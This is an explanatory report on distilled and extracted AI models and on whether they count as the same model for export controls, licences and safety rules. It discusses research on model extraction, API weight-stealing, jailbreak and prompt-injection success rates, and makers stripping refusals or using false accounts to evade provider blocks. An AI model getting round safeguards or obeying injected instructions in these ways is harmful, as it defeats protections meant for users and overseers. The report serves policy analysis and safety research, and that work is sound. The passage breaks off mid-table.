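# When a distilled or extracted AI model counts as the same model for export controls, licences and safety rules

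## How one model is copied into another, and what "the same model" can mean

Distillation is a way of making one AI model by training it on the output of another. Engineers call the source model the teacher and the new one the student. Companies distil their own large models into small ones that cost less to run, and some distil a competitor's models. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, as Sokhansanj (2026) recounts in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*.

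Most of the rules that might apply to a student model were developed for models with a known file and a known maker. Export controls apply to a file, licence terms come with a download, and safety statutes bind whoever trained a system above a given size. A student model has a new file and often a new maker, but it may still behave much like the teacher model it was trained to imitate. Whether the teacher's restrictions should also apply to the student depends on what "the same model" means, which in turn depends on what was transferred from one to the other.

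### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model is a very large formula, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in it, often billions of them. The *Glossary* of NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine the model's output. Anyone who has the weights and the hardware can run the model. The owner of a closed model therefore keeps the weights private and sells answers, usually through an API, which lets a customer's software send questions and receive text. The owner of an open-weight model lets the public download the weights.

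A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model's formula gives a score to every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Software draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the formula again.

Training is the search for good weights. The software runs the model on a passage, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and calculates a penalty called the loss. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process over a very large amount of text. Lawmakers have usually measured the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic steps, or training operations. A 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations.

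Developers train models in stages. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) write in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that pre-training and fine-tuning use the same basic operations but differ in amount, data and effect. Pre-training takes most of the computation and gives the model its broad abilities. Fine-tuning continues from the pre-trained weights on a smaller, selected set of examples, to adapt the model to a task, make it follow instructions or teach it to refuse dangerous requests. In three model families that Pistillo and Villalobos charted, fine-tuning took less than a tenth as many operations as the original training.

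### The routes, from closest to loosest

Copying the weights file gives the closest match to the original model. A common variant is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Every number in the file changes slightly, but the architecture stays the same and no training is needed. Fine-tuning gives the next closest match, because the maker starts with a copy of the weights and adjusts them with further training.

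In distillation, the student model receives the teacher's outputs but none of its weights. The student has its own weights, often fewer and differently arranged. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the method its name and rationale in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wrote that people tend to identify a model's knowledge with its parameter values, and that a more abstract view treats it as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs. On that more abstract view, a second set of weights can hold the same knowledge.

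Their method uses the teacher's whole list of probabilities, including those for wrong answers. An image of a BMW has a very small chance of passing for a garbage truck, but a far larger chance than of passing for a carrot, and such ratios show how the teacher generalises. A confident teacher gives wrong answers probabilities so close to zero that they barely affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide every score z by a "temperature" τ before applying softmax, which flattens the list:

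$$p_i(\tau)=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The student then minimises a weighted sum of two penalties, one for departing from the teacher's flattened probabilities and one for missing the correct answer:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\Big[-\tau^2\sum_i p_i^{\text{teacher}}(\tau)\,\ln p_i^{\text{student}}(\tau)\Big]+\alpha\Big[-\ln p_{\text{correct}}^{\text{student}}(1)\Big]$$

The teacher's probabilities affect the student's weights less as the temperature τ rises, in proportion to 1/τ². Multiplying the teacher-matching penalty by τ² keeps the two penalties in balance when an engineer changes the temperature. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a low weight α on the correct answer.

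Suppose the question is which metal is liquid at room temperature, and the possible answers are mercury, gallium and iron. Mercury is right. Gallium is wrong but close, since it melts just below 30°C, and iron is far off.

| Answer | Teacher's score | Teacher, τ = 1 | Teacher, τ = 2 | Student's score | Student, τ = 1 | Student, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 4 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 3 | 84.4% | 62.9% |
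| Gallium | 2 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 0 | 4.2% | 14.0% |
| Iron | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 1 | 11.4% | 23.1% |

Both models rank mercury first, so a test that scored only the top answer would show no difference between them. At τ = 2 the teacher penalty is −4 × (0.665 ln 0.629 + 0.245 ln 0.140 + 0.090 ln 0.231), or about 3.69. A perfect match would lower it to 3.33. The penalty for the correct answer is −ln 0.844, or 0.17, and with α = 0.2 the total is 2.98. The teacher penalty pushes the student's score for gallium up and its score for iron down, so the student learns something about metals that the answer "mercury" alone does not contain.

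Training a small network to match a larger one can make it much more accurate. In an experiment by Hinton and colleagues, the larger network, called the teacher, made 67 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when trained to match the teacher. They also distilled a student network without showing it any 3s. After they corrected one number in the student, a bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

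Most outsiders cannot see the teacher's probabilities, so they distil on its text, which copies the teacher less closely. Closed models such as GPT and Gemini generally return only text, according to *EvoOPD* (2026), a paper on distilling such models. The student's maker collects the teacher's answers and fine-tunes the student on them as ordinary training text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows mathematically that the loss becomes that of ordinary fine-tuning, because the teacher's probabilities are replaced by a 1 for the token that appeared and a 0 for every other token.

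In the metals example, the maker sees only the word "mercury". Training on it lowers the student's score for iron, but also for gallium, which the teacher's probabilities would have raised. The maker could in principle recover the missing information by repeating the question and counting the answers, because sampled answers give an unbiased estimate of the teacher's probabilities, as *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, notes. But estimating the teacher's 1.6% for iron to within a tenth of its value (one standard error) would take about 6,200 repetitions, compared with a single query if the probabilities were visible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one sampled token carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the full list of probabilities contains 100,000 numbers.

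Text alone gives the student less information per query, but it can still provide a lot overall, because a long answer has thousands of tokens and some teachers also show their reasoning. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by simply fine-tuning smaller Qwen and Llama models on text generated by R1, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). *SODA* (2026), another paper on distilling closed models, describes fine-tuning on the teacher's text as the dominant approach when only text is available.

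A teacher can also judge the student's work. In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own attempts and is rewarded according to how they are marked, which the teacher can do. If the teacher returns only "right" or "wrong", each attempt yields at most one bit of information, however long it is. Thinking Machines contrasts this with distillation, where the information grows with the number of tokens. A teacher can also give more detailed feedback. One that reveals its probabilities can grade an attempt token by token, and *EvoOPD* has closed teachers write corrections in words. But when the teacher gives only right-or-wrong marks, the student's training data need not contain any of the teacher's text, so a rule that counted such text would find none.

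The last route is independent development, in which the maker never uses the other model. Two companies that use much the same public text and training methods can produce models with similar abilities.

Security researchers use "extraction" to mean querying a model one does not control in order to rebuild its weights or behaviour. The same queries can also be part of distillation, which is a training method and does not depend on who controls the original model.

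### Being right and being alike

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) classifies model extraction by the extractor's goal. Someone who wants a free product needs accuracy, meaning correct answers, and has no use for the original's mistakes. Someone who wants a copy on which to search for inputs that will fool the original needs fidelity, which is how often the copy gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. The highest degree of fidelity is functional equivalence, where the copy matches the original on every possible input.

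In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled student models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. On mathematics problems, they found no statistically significant correlation between a student's score and its agreement with its teacher.

A quantised copy can score almost the same as the original model and still answer some questions differently. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) reduced the weights of one 7-billion-weight model to 4 bits each. Its score on a test of everyday physical reasoning went from 68.9% to 68.7%, but 4.84% of its answers changed, or about 89 of 1,838. The newly correct answers almost offset the newly wrong ones.

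High agreement between two models is weak evidence that one descends from the other, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* with two models trained independently, one right on 75% of a test and the other on 95%. At least one of them is wrong on at most 30% of the questions, so they must agree on at least 70%. To tell whether a student agrees with its teacher because of distillation or because both are accurate, they train a second student by the same procedure from an unrelated teacher, then check whether the first student agrees with the first teacher more than the second student does. A regulator examining a finished model from a foreign laboratory has no such second student for comparison.

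### Why comparing files does not help

It is easy to check whether one file is an exact copy of another. A program computes a short fingerprint of each file, called a hash, and two files with the same hash are for all practical purposes the same file. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, relied on this when she downloaded a Llama model from an unofficial site whose files had the same hashes as the official release.

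A mismatch between hashes, however, proves almost nothing, because changing one weight in the last decimal place changes the hash. Larger changes can also leave a model's behaviour intact. Jagielski and colleagues show that, in a common type of network, multiplying the numbers going into a neuron by ten and dividing those coming out by ten leaves the output exactly the same. So does reordering the neurons. A vast number of different files can therefore produce identical behaviour, and someone who rebuilds such a network from its answers can at best recover one of them, not necessarily the original. Jagielski and colleagues did this for small two-layer networks, using high-precision outputs. They also proved that deciding whether two networks behave identically on every input is NP-hard even when both sets of weights are available, which means that no known method is fast in all cases.

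If the file is the wrong thing to compare, that leaves where the model came from, what it does, and how its maker got access to the source model.

### Lineage, similarity and conduct

A lineage test classifies a model by what its maker built it from. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, contained an early version. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, its "covered model derivative" category included an unmodified copy of a regulated model, a copy with changes other than fine-tuning, a copy fine-tuned with fewer than 3×10^25 operations, and a copy combined with other software. Because all four begin with a copy, a student model, whose maker copies no weights, would on a natural reading have fallen outside the category. A legislature can widen a lineage test to cover training on another model's outputs, but then it has to set a minimum amount, because a single teacher-written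 paragraph in a training set can hardly be enough to make the student a derivative.

A similarity test classifies a model by its abilities or behaviour, regardless of its origin. An earlier draft of the same Californian bill used this kind of test. It would have covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform at least as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

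Similarity of behaviour is harder to define than a benchmark score. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) defines it formally, using an idea from cryptography. A tester puts a limited number of questions to a hidden model and guesses whether it is the teacher or the student. The student counts as indistinguishable if no tester in a stated class, with a stated budget, does better than chance by more than a chosen margin. In one of the paper's trials, distillation cut the tester's advantage over chance from 0.158 to 0.081, on a scale where 0 means guessing at random and 0.5 means always being right. Someone still has to choose the questions, the budget and the margin, and a different choice can change whether the student counts as indistinguishable.

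A model can be made directly from another model's weights and still behave like a different model. When Felicio rounded models down to 2 bits per weight, between 94% and 100% of their token choices changed. Models changed that much are probably useless.

A conduct test is based on how the student model's maker gained access to the teacher, rather than on the student itself. Sokhansanj argues for this approach. He writes that distillation copies neither weights nor code and uses the kind of answers any customer could get, so the law should target the use of false accounts and the evasion of providers' blocks. American laboratories accuse Chinese rivals of using these methods. The weakness of a conduct test is that a dangerous student model passes if its maker gained access to the teacher honestly.

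### Five models to try the rules on

Five imaginary models illustrate these differences. Each is related in some way to a teacher, T, which is a closed model. T's owner used 2×10^26 operations to train it, and trained it to refuse dangerous requests.

1. The **quantised copy** is T's own weights, stored with fewer bits.
2. The **fine-tune** is T's weights after further training on new examples.
3. The **heavy student** is a smaller model than T. Its maker used 3×10^24 training operations, at a compute cost of $6 million, and spent 40% of those operations on T's unpublished outputs, meaning answers that came from querying T and not from the open web.
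4. The **light student** is the same in every respect, except that T's unpublished outputs account for 5% of the operations.
5. The **independent model** matches T's benchmark scores, and its maker never touched T.

Making each student took 1.5% of the operations that went into T. The heavy student's maker used 1.2×10^24 operations on T's answers, and the light student's maker used 1.5×10^23. Neither maker copied any of T's weights.

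A lineage test based only on weights covers the quantised copy and the fine-tune. If the test also includes outputs, it can cover both students, and the question becomes whether to set the threshold above 5%, above 40% or somewhere between. No lineage test covers the independent model. A similarity test set at T's benchmark scores does, but it may well miss the heavy student, which could be too small to score as high as T. The descriptions deliberately leave conduct open. T's owner might have made the quantised copy for its own customers, or a thief might have made it from a stolen file. The heavy student's maker might have had a contract covering every query, while the light student's maker might have used a few thousand accounts in false names.

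## How much capability a student takes from its teacher

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a large model called R1, together with six smaller models trained on text generated by R1. DeepSeek disclosed which base models it started from, how much of R1's text it used, and how one of the same base models performed when trained without that text. These details make the release useful evidence even though newer systems have long since outscored these models.

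### DeepSeek's R1 students

R1 is a reasoning model, which means that before it answers, it writes out long reasoning in which it tries approaches and checks them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek produced this behaviour mainly by reinforcement learning. For a first version, R1-Zero, the training software rewarded correct final answers and a set format, but placed no conditions on the reasoning itself. During that training, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then made R1 with further rounds of training, partly to make the reasoning readable and to improve performance on general tasks such as writing.

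DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples generated with R1, averaging some 5,400 tokens each, on mathematics, programming, science, logic and general requests. It fine-tuned six open-weight student models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on this text, in two or three passes. It did not train the students with reinforcement learning, though it thought doing so could raise their scores substantially.

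Each score in the table is the percentage of single attempts that gave the right answer. MATH-500 tests competition mathematics, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science with four-option multiple-choice questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | Base model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
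| Student, 70 billion weights | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Student, 32 billion | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 14 billion | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 8 billion | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student, 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
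| Reinforcement learning only, 32 billion | Qwen2.5-32B | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32-billion-weight student came within about 7 points of R1 on AIME and 3 on MATH-500. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. The students' scores depended on the choice of base model as well as its size. The 70-billion-weight Llama student scored slightly below the 32-billion-weight Qwen student on AIME, and the 8-billion-weight Llama student scored below the 7-billion-weight Qwen student, which was built on a base model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics.

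Qwen2.5-32B was already a capable model, so the distilled model's high scores do not by themselves show how much came from R1. DeepSeek therefore applied reinforcement learning directly to the same base model, using none of R1's text. The model made over five million attempts at problems, 512 in each of more than 10,000 steps. It ended at 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model. The 47.0% was about level with the 50.0% scored by QwQ-32B-Preview, the Qwen team's own reasoning model of the same size.

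This is close to the comparison a regulator would want, because it sets the student against what its maker could have built without the teacher. But it is only one comparison, and it used DeepSeek's own recipe for reinforcement learning. A better recipe might have narrowed the gap. A smaller trial gave a similar result. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which is too old to have been trained on any reasoning model's output, and it reached 22.3% on AIME. The 7-billion-weight student reached 55.5%, but it started from a newer base model, so R1's output explains only part of the difference.

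A student may need very little of the teacher's text. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes fine-tuning the same Qwen2.5-32B base on only 920 examples, consisting of every available AIME problem from 1983 to 2023 with R1's response to each. The resulting model beat the best models that other groups had made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base. The tests included the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers, which closely resemble the training problems, and a different competition, HMMT. Since 920 solutions seem too few to teach a model much mathematics, it is more likely that the base model already had most of the knowledge it needed and that training on R1's text taught it how to work through a long problem.

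The amount of teacher text is therefore a poor guide to its effect. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples total roughly 4.3 billion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion, so even three passes over R1's text make up less than 0.1% of any student's training. Among the five example models, the light student used 5% of its training operations on T's outputs, more than fifty times that share. A lineage test with a 5% minimum would miss all six of DeepSeek's students, including the one that beat its reinforcement-learning counterpart by 25.6 points on AIME.

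### What changed after 2023

Two years earlier, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley had found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that students took on very little of their teacher's ability. The group fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations gathered from public websites and chat servers. Even so, crowd workers who compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

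The students did much worse on tests with definite right answers. On Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 31%. The 13-billion-weight LLaMA model scored 20% before it trained on ChatGPT's conversations and 15% afterwards. The students did not improve on a general knowledge exam or a programming test either.

The students had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the most heavily trained student also used one 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the base model before this training. A second answer from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time. In one example, a student explained a machine-learning method in ChatGPT's confident, orderly format but got it completely wrong. Crowd workers who did not know the subject could easily miss such errors.

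Imitating ChatGPT on a narrower task worked better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions. Training on them raised the 13-billion-weight model's score from 20% to 27%, almost two thirds of the way to ChatGPT's. Using a larger base model also helped far more than adding conversations. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to bring out knowledge it already has from pre-training, and that the gap would close only with an unwieldy amount of imitation data or with better base models.

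In 2025 DeepSeek used nearly thirty times as much teacher text as the Berkeley group had, and it started from better base models. Qwen2.5 had trained on up to eighteen times as much text as the LLaMA models of 2023. Unlike the earlier teacher text, R1's examples contained the whole working, and many answered problems with checkable solutions. The increase in teacher text was probably the least important of these changes, because 920 examples were enough in the later experiment, fewer than the 6,000 that Gudibande and colleagues used for a single narrow task.

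The R1 students therefore fit the 2023 findings better than they might seem to, because they are narrow imitations built on a strong base model, and DeepSeek tested them on the kinds of problem their training examples covered. R1 was also an unusually open teacher because it shows its reasoning, which the owner of a closed model can hide. Sokhansanj writes that there is no evidence that distillers have obtained the full private reasoning of American models. Results from R1 may therefore overstate what someone could get from a closed teacher such as T.

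### Student size and teacher strength

It seems natural to assume that a stronger teacher makes a stronger student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested this by training students and teachers of many sizes, from 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. They fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss on ordinary text, with errors of around 1% or less:

$$L_S = L_T + h\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{a}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{b}}\right)^{c},\qquad h=\frac{L_T^{-p}}{(1+r^{1/f})^{qf}},\qquad r=\frac{L_T}{d\,\widetilde{L}_S}$$

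L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. N_S is the number of weights in the student, and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. L̃_S is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and r measures how L_T compares with L̃_S. The factor h reflects how hard the teacher is for the student to imitate. The remaining letters are positive constants estimated from the experiments. The bracket containing N_S and D_S shrinks as the student grows or gets more data, so a very large student with unlimited data would approach its teacher's loss.

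The teacher's size and training data enter the formula only through the teacher's loss, L_T. So two teachers with the same loss produce equally good students, even if one took ten times as many operations to train. A rule that counts the teacher's training operations therefore uses only a rough proxy for what the student received.

A better teacher lowers the first term, L_T, but raises h, because a very good teacher is harder for a small student to imitate. Past some point the rise in h outweighs the fall in L_T, and a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that the best teacher for a given student gets stronger as the student gets larger. The heavy student in the five examples is a good deal smaller than T, so it might have learned more from a weaker model.

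They also found that ordinary training always catches up with distillation given enough data or computation, though it needs more of either to do so when the student is larger. If the developer also has to train the teacher, and wants only one student, ordinary training is better from the start. Distillation saves effort when the teacher already exists or will have other uses. A company that queries a competitor's model has this advantage, since the competitor has already paid for the training.

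These results come from students trained on the teacher's full output probabilities over ordinary web text. DeepSeek fine-tuned finished base models using only text sampled from the teacher, mostly on problems that need long reasoning. The capacity gap may well appear in those students too, but the constants in the formula would not apply.

### Agreement with the teacher

Stanton and colleagues tested how closely a student can match its teacher using image classifiers, where they could control everything about the teacher. On handwritten digits, a small network distilled into another of the same design agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a single network distilled into another of the same design stayed below 80% agreement, even with many extra images. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best of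 many training methods reached 86%. Students of an entirely different teacher often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did. Agreement was also low on a text task, judging whether film reviews were favourable.

The identical student was large enough to copy its teacher exactly, but training didn't find the weights to do so. In a simplified version of the experiment, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of its training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of the teacher's weights and random numbers. Training settled on a different solution when the teacher's share of the mixture was 25% or less, but agreement rose to nearly 100% when it was 37.5%. In these experiments, near-perfect agreement on a hard task required already having the teacher's weights.

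Jagielski and colleagues found a similar limit in extraction. They trained copies of a clothing classifier on its answers, and the copies' agreement with the original on test images levelled off at about 93.4%. Reusing the original's random starting weights and order of training examples raised this only to 93.7%. The remaining disagreement came from tiny variations in the hardware's arithmetic, which grew during training. On images of random noise, agreement fell to between 59% and 66%. A copy that closely matches the original on ordinary inputs can therefore behave quite differently on strange ones, which are often the inputs that matter in a safety test.

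Accuracy was far easier to obtain. A copy of another image classifier, made with 4,000 queries and a large collection of unlabelled photographs, scored 93.3%, compared with 95.8% for the original. Jagielski and colleagues also copied a model trained on a billion Instagram pictures. On a measure that counts the top five guesses, a copy trained on the model's answers to about 1.3 million images agreed with it 96.2% of the time. A network of the same design trained on public labels instead of the model's answers agreed 95.1% of the time, so access to the original added about one percentage point.

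The evidence for language models is thinner and mixed. Ramesh and colleagues found that on two sets of arithmetic word problems, students that agreed more with the teacher tended to score lower. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that when models were distilled into others of the same design on small datasets, students that agreed more with the teacher improved more, although agreement was also below 100%. The two results are compatible if a student gains by following a good teacher on most questions and departing from it where it is wrong.

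DeepSeek published its students' benchmark scores but not how often their answers matched R1's. On GPQA Diamond, R1 was right 71.5% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter student 62.1%. With those scores, the two models could give the same answer to anywhere from 34% to 91% of the questions, depending on how their mistakes overlap. A similarity test based on benchmark scores would not distinguish between those extremes.

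### Recovering weights through an API

Distillation gives the student its own weights. Separately, outsiders have so far been able to recover a small part of a teacher's actual weights through an API. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in total. This layer converts the model's internal values into a score for each token. OpenAI had approved the experiment, and the recovered weights were almost identical to the real ones after correcting for a transformation that the models' answers alone cannot reveal.

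Carlini and colleagues learned the width of several models, meaning how many internal values feed the last layer, including 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. Finding the width cost $200 for one version of GPT-3.5 and $800 for another. OpenAI confirmed those two widths but asked the researchers to keep them private. The researchers estimated that extracting the full last layer would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, but did not attempt it.

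The last layer is a small fraction of a large model. Carlini and colleagues also tried their method on open-weight models. In the 65-billion-weight LLaMA model, the last layer has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total. This layer cannot produce text on its own. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover more of the model, and thought that knowing the layer had no immediate practical consequences. The earlier methods that recover entire small networks do not work on commercial language models.

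OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. Research has advanced slowly. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) still treats the last layer as the part an outsider can recover. It shows that queries can also reveal a narrowing in the model's structure one layer deeper, but this is much less information than the weights.

No known method extracts a working set of weights through an API, so anyone using T's API to obtain its abilities will distil it. Of the five examples, the quantised copy and the fine-tune both require T's weights.

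### Which abilities carry over

The comparison on Qwen2.5-32B gives a rough measure of which abilities transferred best through R1's text. On AIME, the distilled model closed 78% of the gap between the model trained only by reinforcement learning and R1 itself. It closed 66% on LiveCodeBench and 43% on GPQA Diamond. The figure for MATH-500 is 47%, but it means little because all three models scored above 91%. A good method and careful checking help with mathematics and programming problems. Graduate science questions also require facts, and a few thousand tokens of worked reasoning cannot supply facts that the base model never learned.

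The difference is clearest in the smallest student, which has 1.5 billion weights. It scored 28.9% on AIME, three times GPT-4o's score, but only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4o and 25% for guessing. The 2023 study found the same weakness when students trained on ChatGPT's conversations got worse at factual questions. Style, format and methods of reasoning pass easily from teacher to student, while broad knowledge depends mainly on the student's own size and pre-training. Refusals and other safety behaviour do not fit neatly into either group.

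DeepSeek tested R1 on several abilities for which its paper gives no student scores. For example, R1 fixed 49.2% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real bug reports, and correctly answered 30.1% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA. These missing scores matter most for agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. If a student made the same choice as its teacher 95% of the time at each step, independently, it would follow the teacher's path through a 20-step task only 36% of the time. The student might still succeed by another path, so this figure does not predict how often it would fail. But because small differences add up over many steps, scores on single questions are weak evidence of how well a student would work as an agent.

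The largest open question is how much of the leading Chinese models' ability comes from American models' output. According to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents show increasingly sophisticated use of that output, which could weaken American curbs on chip sales to China. This evidence does not show how much the output contributed to the models' ability. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers have denied that R1's success depended on rivals' output, but their denial does not cover later models.

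Sokhansanj thinks distillation's contribution to a student's capability is unknown and may be modest. He cites Anthropic, which attributed 150,000 exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek had by far the fewest, yet its models are among China's strongest. But a small count need not mean a small effect, since DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are about 160 times the 920 examples that transformed Qwen2.5-32B. However, that model had no previous training in long reasoning, and a laboratory whose models already reason well has less to gain from the same text.

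A direct test would be to train a leading model twice, once with the rival's text and once without, as DeepSeek did on a small scale with Qwen2.5-32B. Only the developers have the data for this, and a second full training run would be expensive.

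## Whether safety behaviour passes to the student

Critics of distillation often argue that a student keeps its teacher's abilities but not its safeguards. Wei and Shu's theoretical paper, *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026), describes capability as "more portable than control" but contains no experiments. Other researchers' experiments fully support the claim for some safeguards and only partly support it for others.

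### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Safety training changes a model's weights so that the model itself declines dangerous requests. Filters, account checks and usage monitoring are separate software that the owner runs around the model. Distillation cannot copy that software, because the student receives only the teacher's answers.

How safely a model behaves in use can depend heavily on separate software. DeepSeek's online service compares each user's message with a list of risky keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to a second model for review and may then withdraw the reply. *DeepSeek-R1* gives results for R1 with and without this filter on 1,120 questions about crime, discrimination and similar subjects. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of them without the filter and 8.5% with it. When DeepSeek added jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round a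 model's safety training, the unsafe share rose to 85.9% without the filter but fell to 4.3% with it. Anyone who downloads R1 gets the weights without the filter, and a student of R1 has no filter unless its maker adds one.

Refusals that come from the teacher's weights can transfer to the student, but only through the training examples. If those examples include refusals, the student learns when to refuse and how to word it. If the maker asked the teacher only harmless questions, or deleted the refusals, any tendency to refuse has to come mostly from the student's own base model. A maker who wants a capable product has a reason to delete refusals, because they don't teach the student skills such as mathematics.

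*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) reports signs that R1's students learned refusals from its text. DeepSeek gave R1 a round of safety training on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe, but has documented no such training for the students. Yamaguchi and colleagues took opening sentences from one student's reasoning about harmful requests and had two students continue from them. On a request about identity theft, one opening led both students to comply almost every time, while another with nearly the same meaning led both to refuse almost every time. One student was built on Llama and the other on Qwen, so R1's text is the most likely source of the shared behaviour. However, the two students' responses did not always match, and few examples have been published.

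An owner that distils its own model can make sure to include its refusals. Alibaba made Qwen3-8B by distilling a much larger Qwen3 model and skipped reinforcement learning for the smaller model. In the tests by Yamaguchi and colleagues, Qwen3-8B still refused more readily than the R1 students.

### The R1 students and their base models

Of DeepSeek's six students, only the one with 70 billion weights started from a model that already had safety training, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this student alongside that Llama model and R1. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model behaved unsafely or the attack worked, so lower is safer.

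| Test | Base model | Student | R1 (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 47.1 | 54.0 | 48.4 |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 72.9 | 77.7 | 92.6 |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 29.6 | 56.8 | 50.4 |
| Phishing conversations | 96.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Jailbreaks | 82.1 | 74.6 | 73.9 |
| Prompt injection (planted instructions that override the task) | 25.1 | 39.0 | 40.2 |

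Zhou and colleagues found that the student resisted jailbreaks somewhat better than its base model did, which contradicts their statement that distillation harmed safety "in all the safety tests". They also observed that reasoning models sometimes notice a danger while working through a request and then answer more safely.

On both jailbreaks and prompt injection, the student moved 92% of the way from its base model's result to R1's, improving on one and worsening on the other. It therefore seems more likely that the student picked up R1's behaviour than that it simply lost its safeguards. However, training on long reasoning examples from any source might have had the same effect, and the study included no Llama model trained to reason without R1's text for comparison.

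Two automated judges also compared the models' answers to harmful requests that both had answered, and rated the student's as more helpful than the base model's. The student's written reasoning was unsafe more often than its final answers (59.6% compared with 54.0% on the test of laws and policies), so a filter that checked only final answers would miss some of the unsafe reasoning.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested all six students in Chinese at the telecoms company China Unicom. They compared each with the "Instruct" version of its base model, which its developer had fine-tuned to follow instructions. One test used multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content, and the other used risky questions that a model should refuse.

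| Student | Risk recognised, Instruct model | Risk recognised, student | Harmful replies, Instruct model | Harmful replies, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 51.5% | 54.4% | 15.8% | 7.1% |
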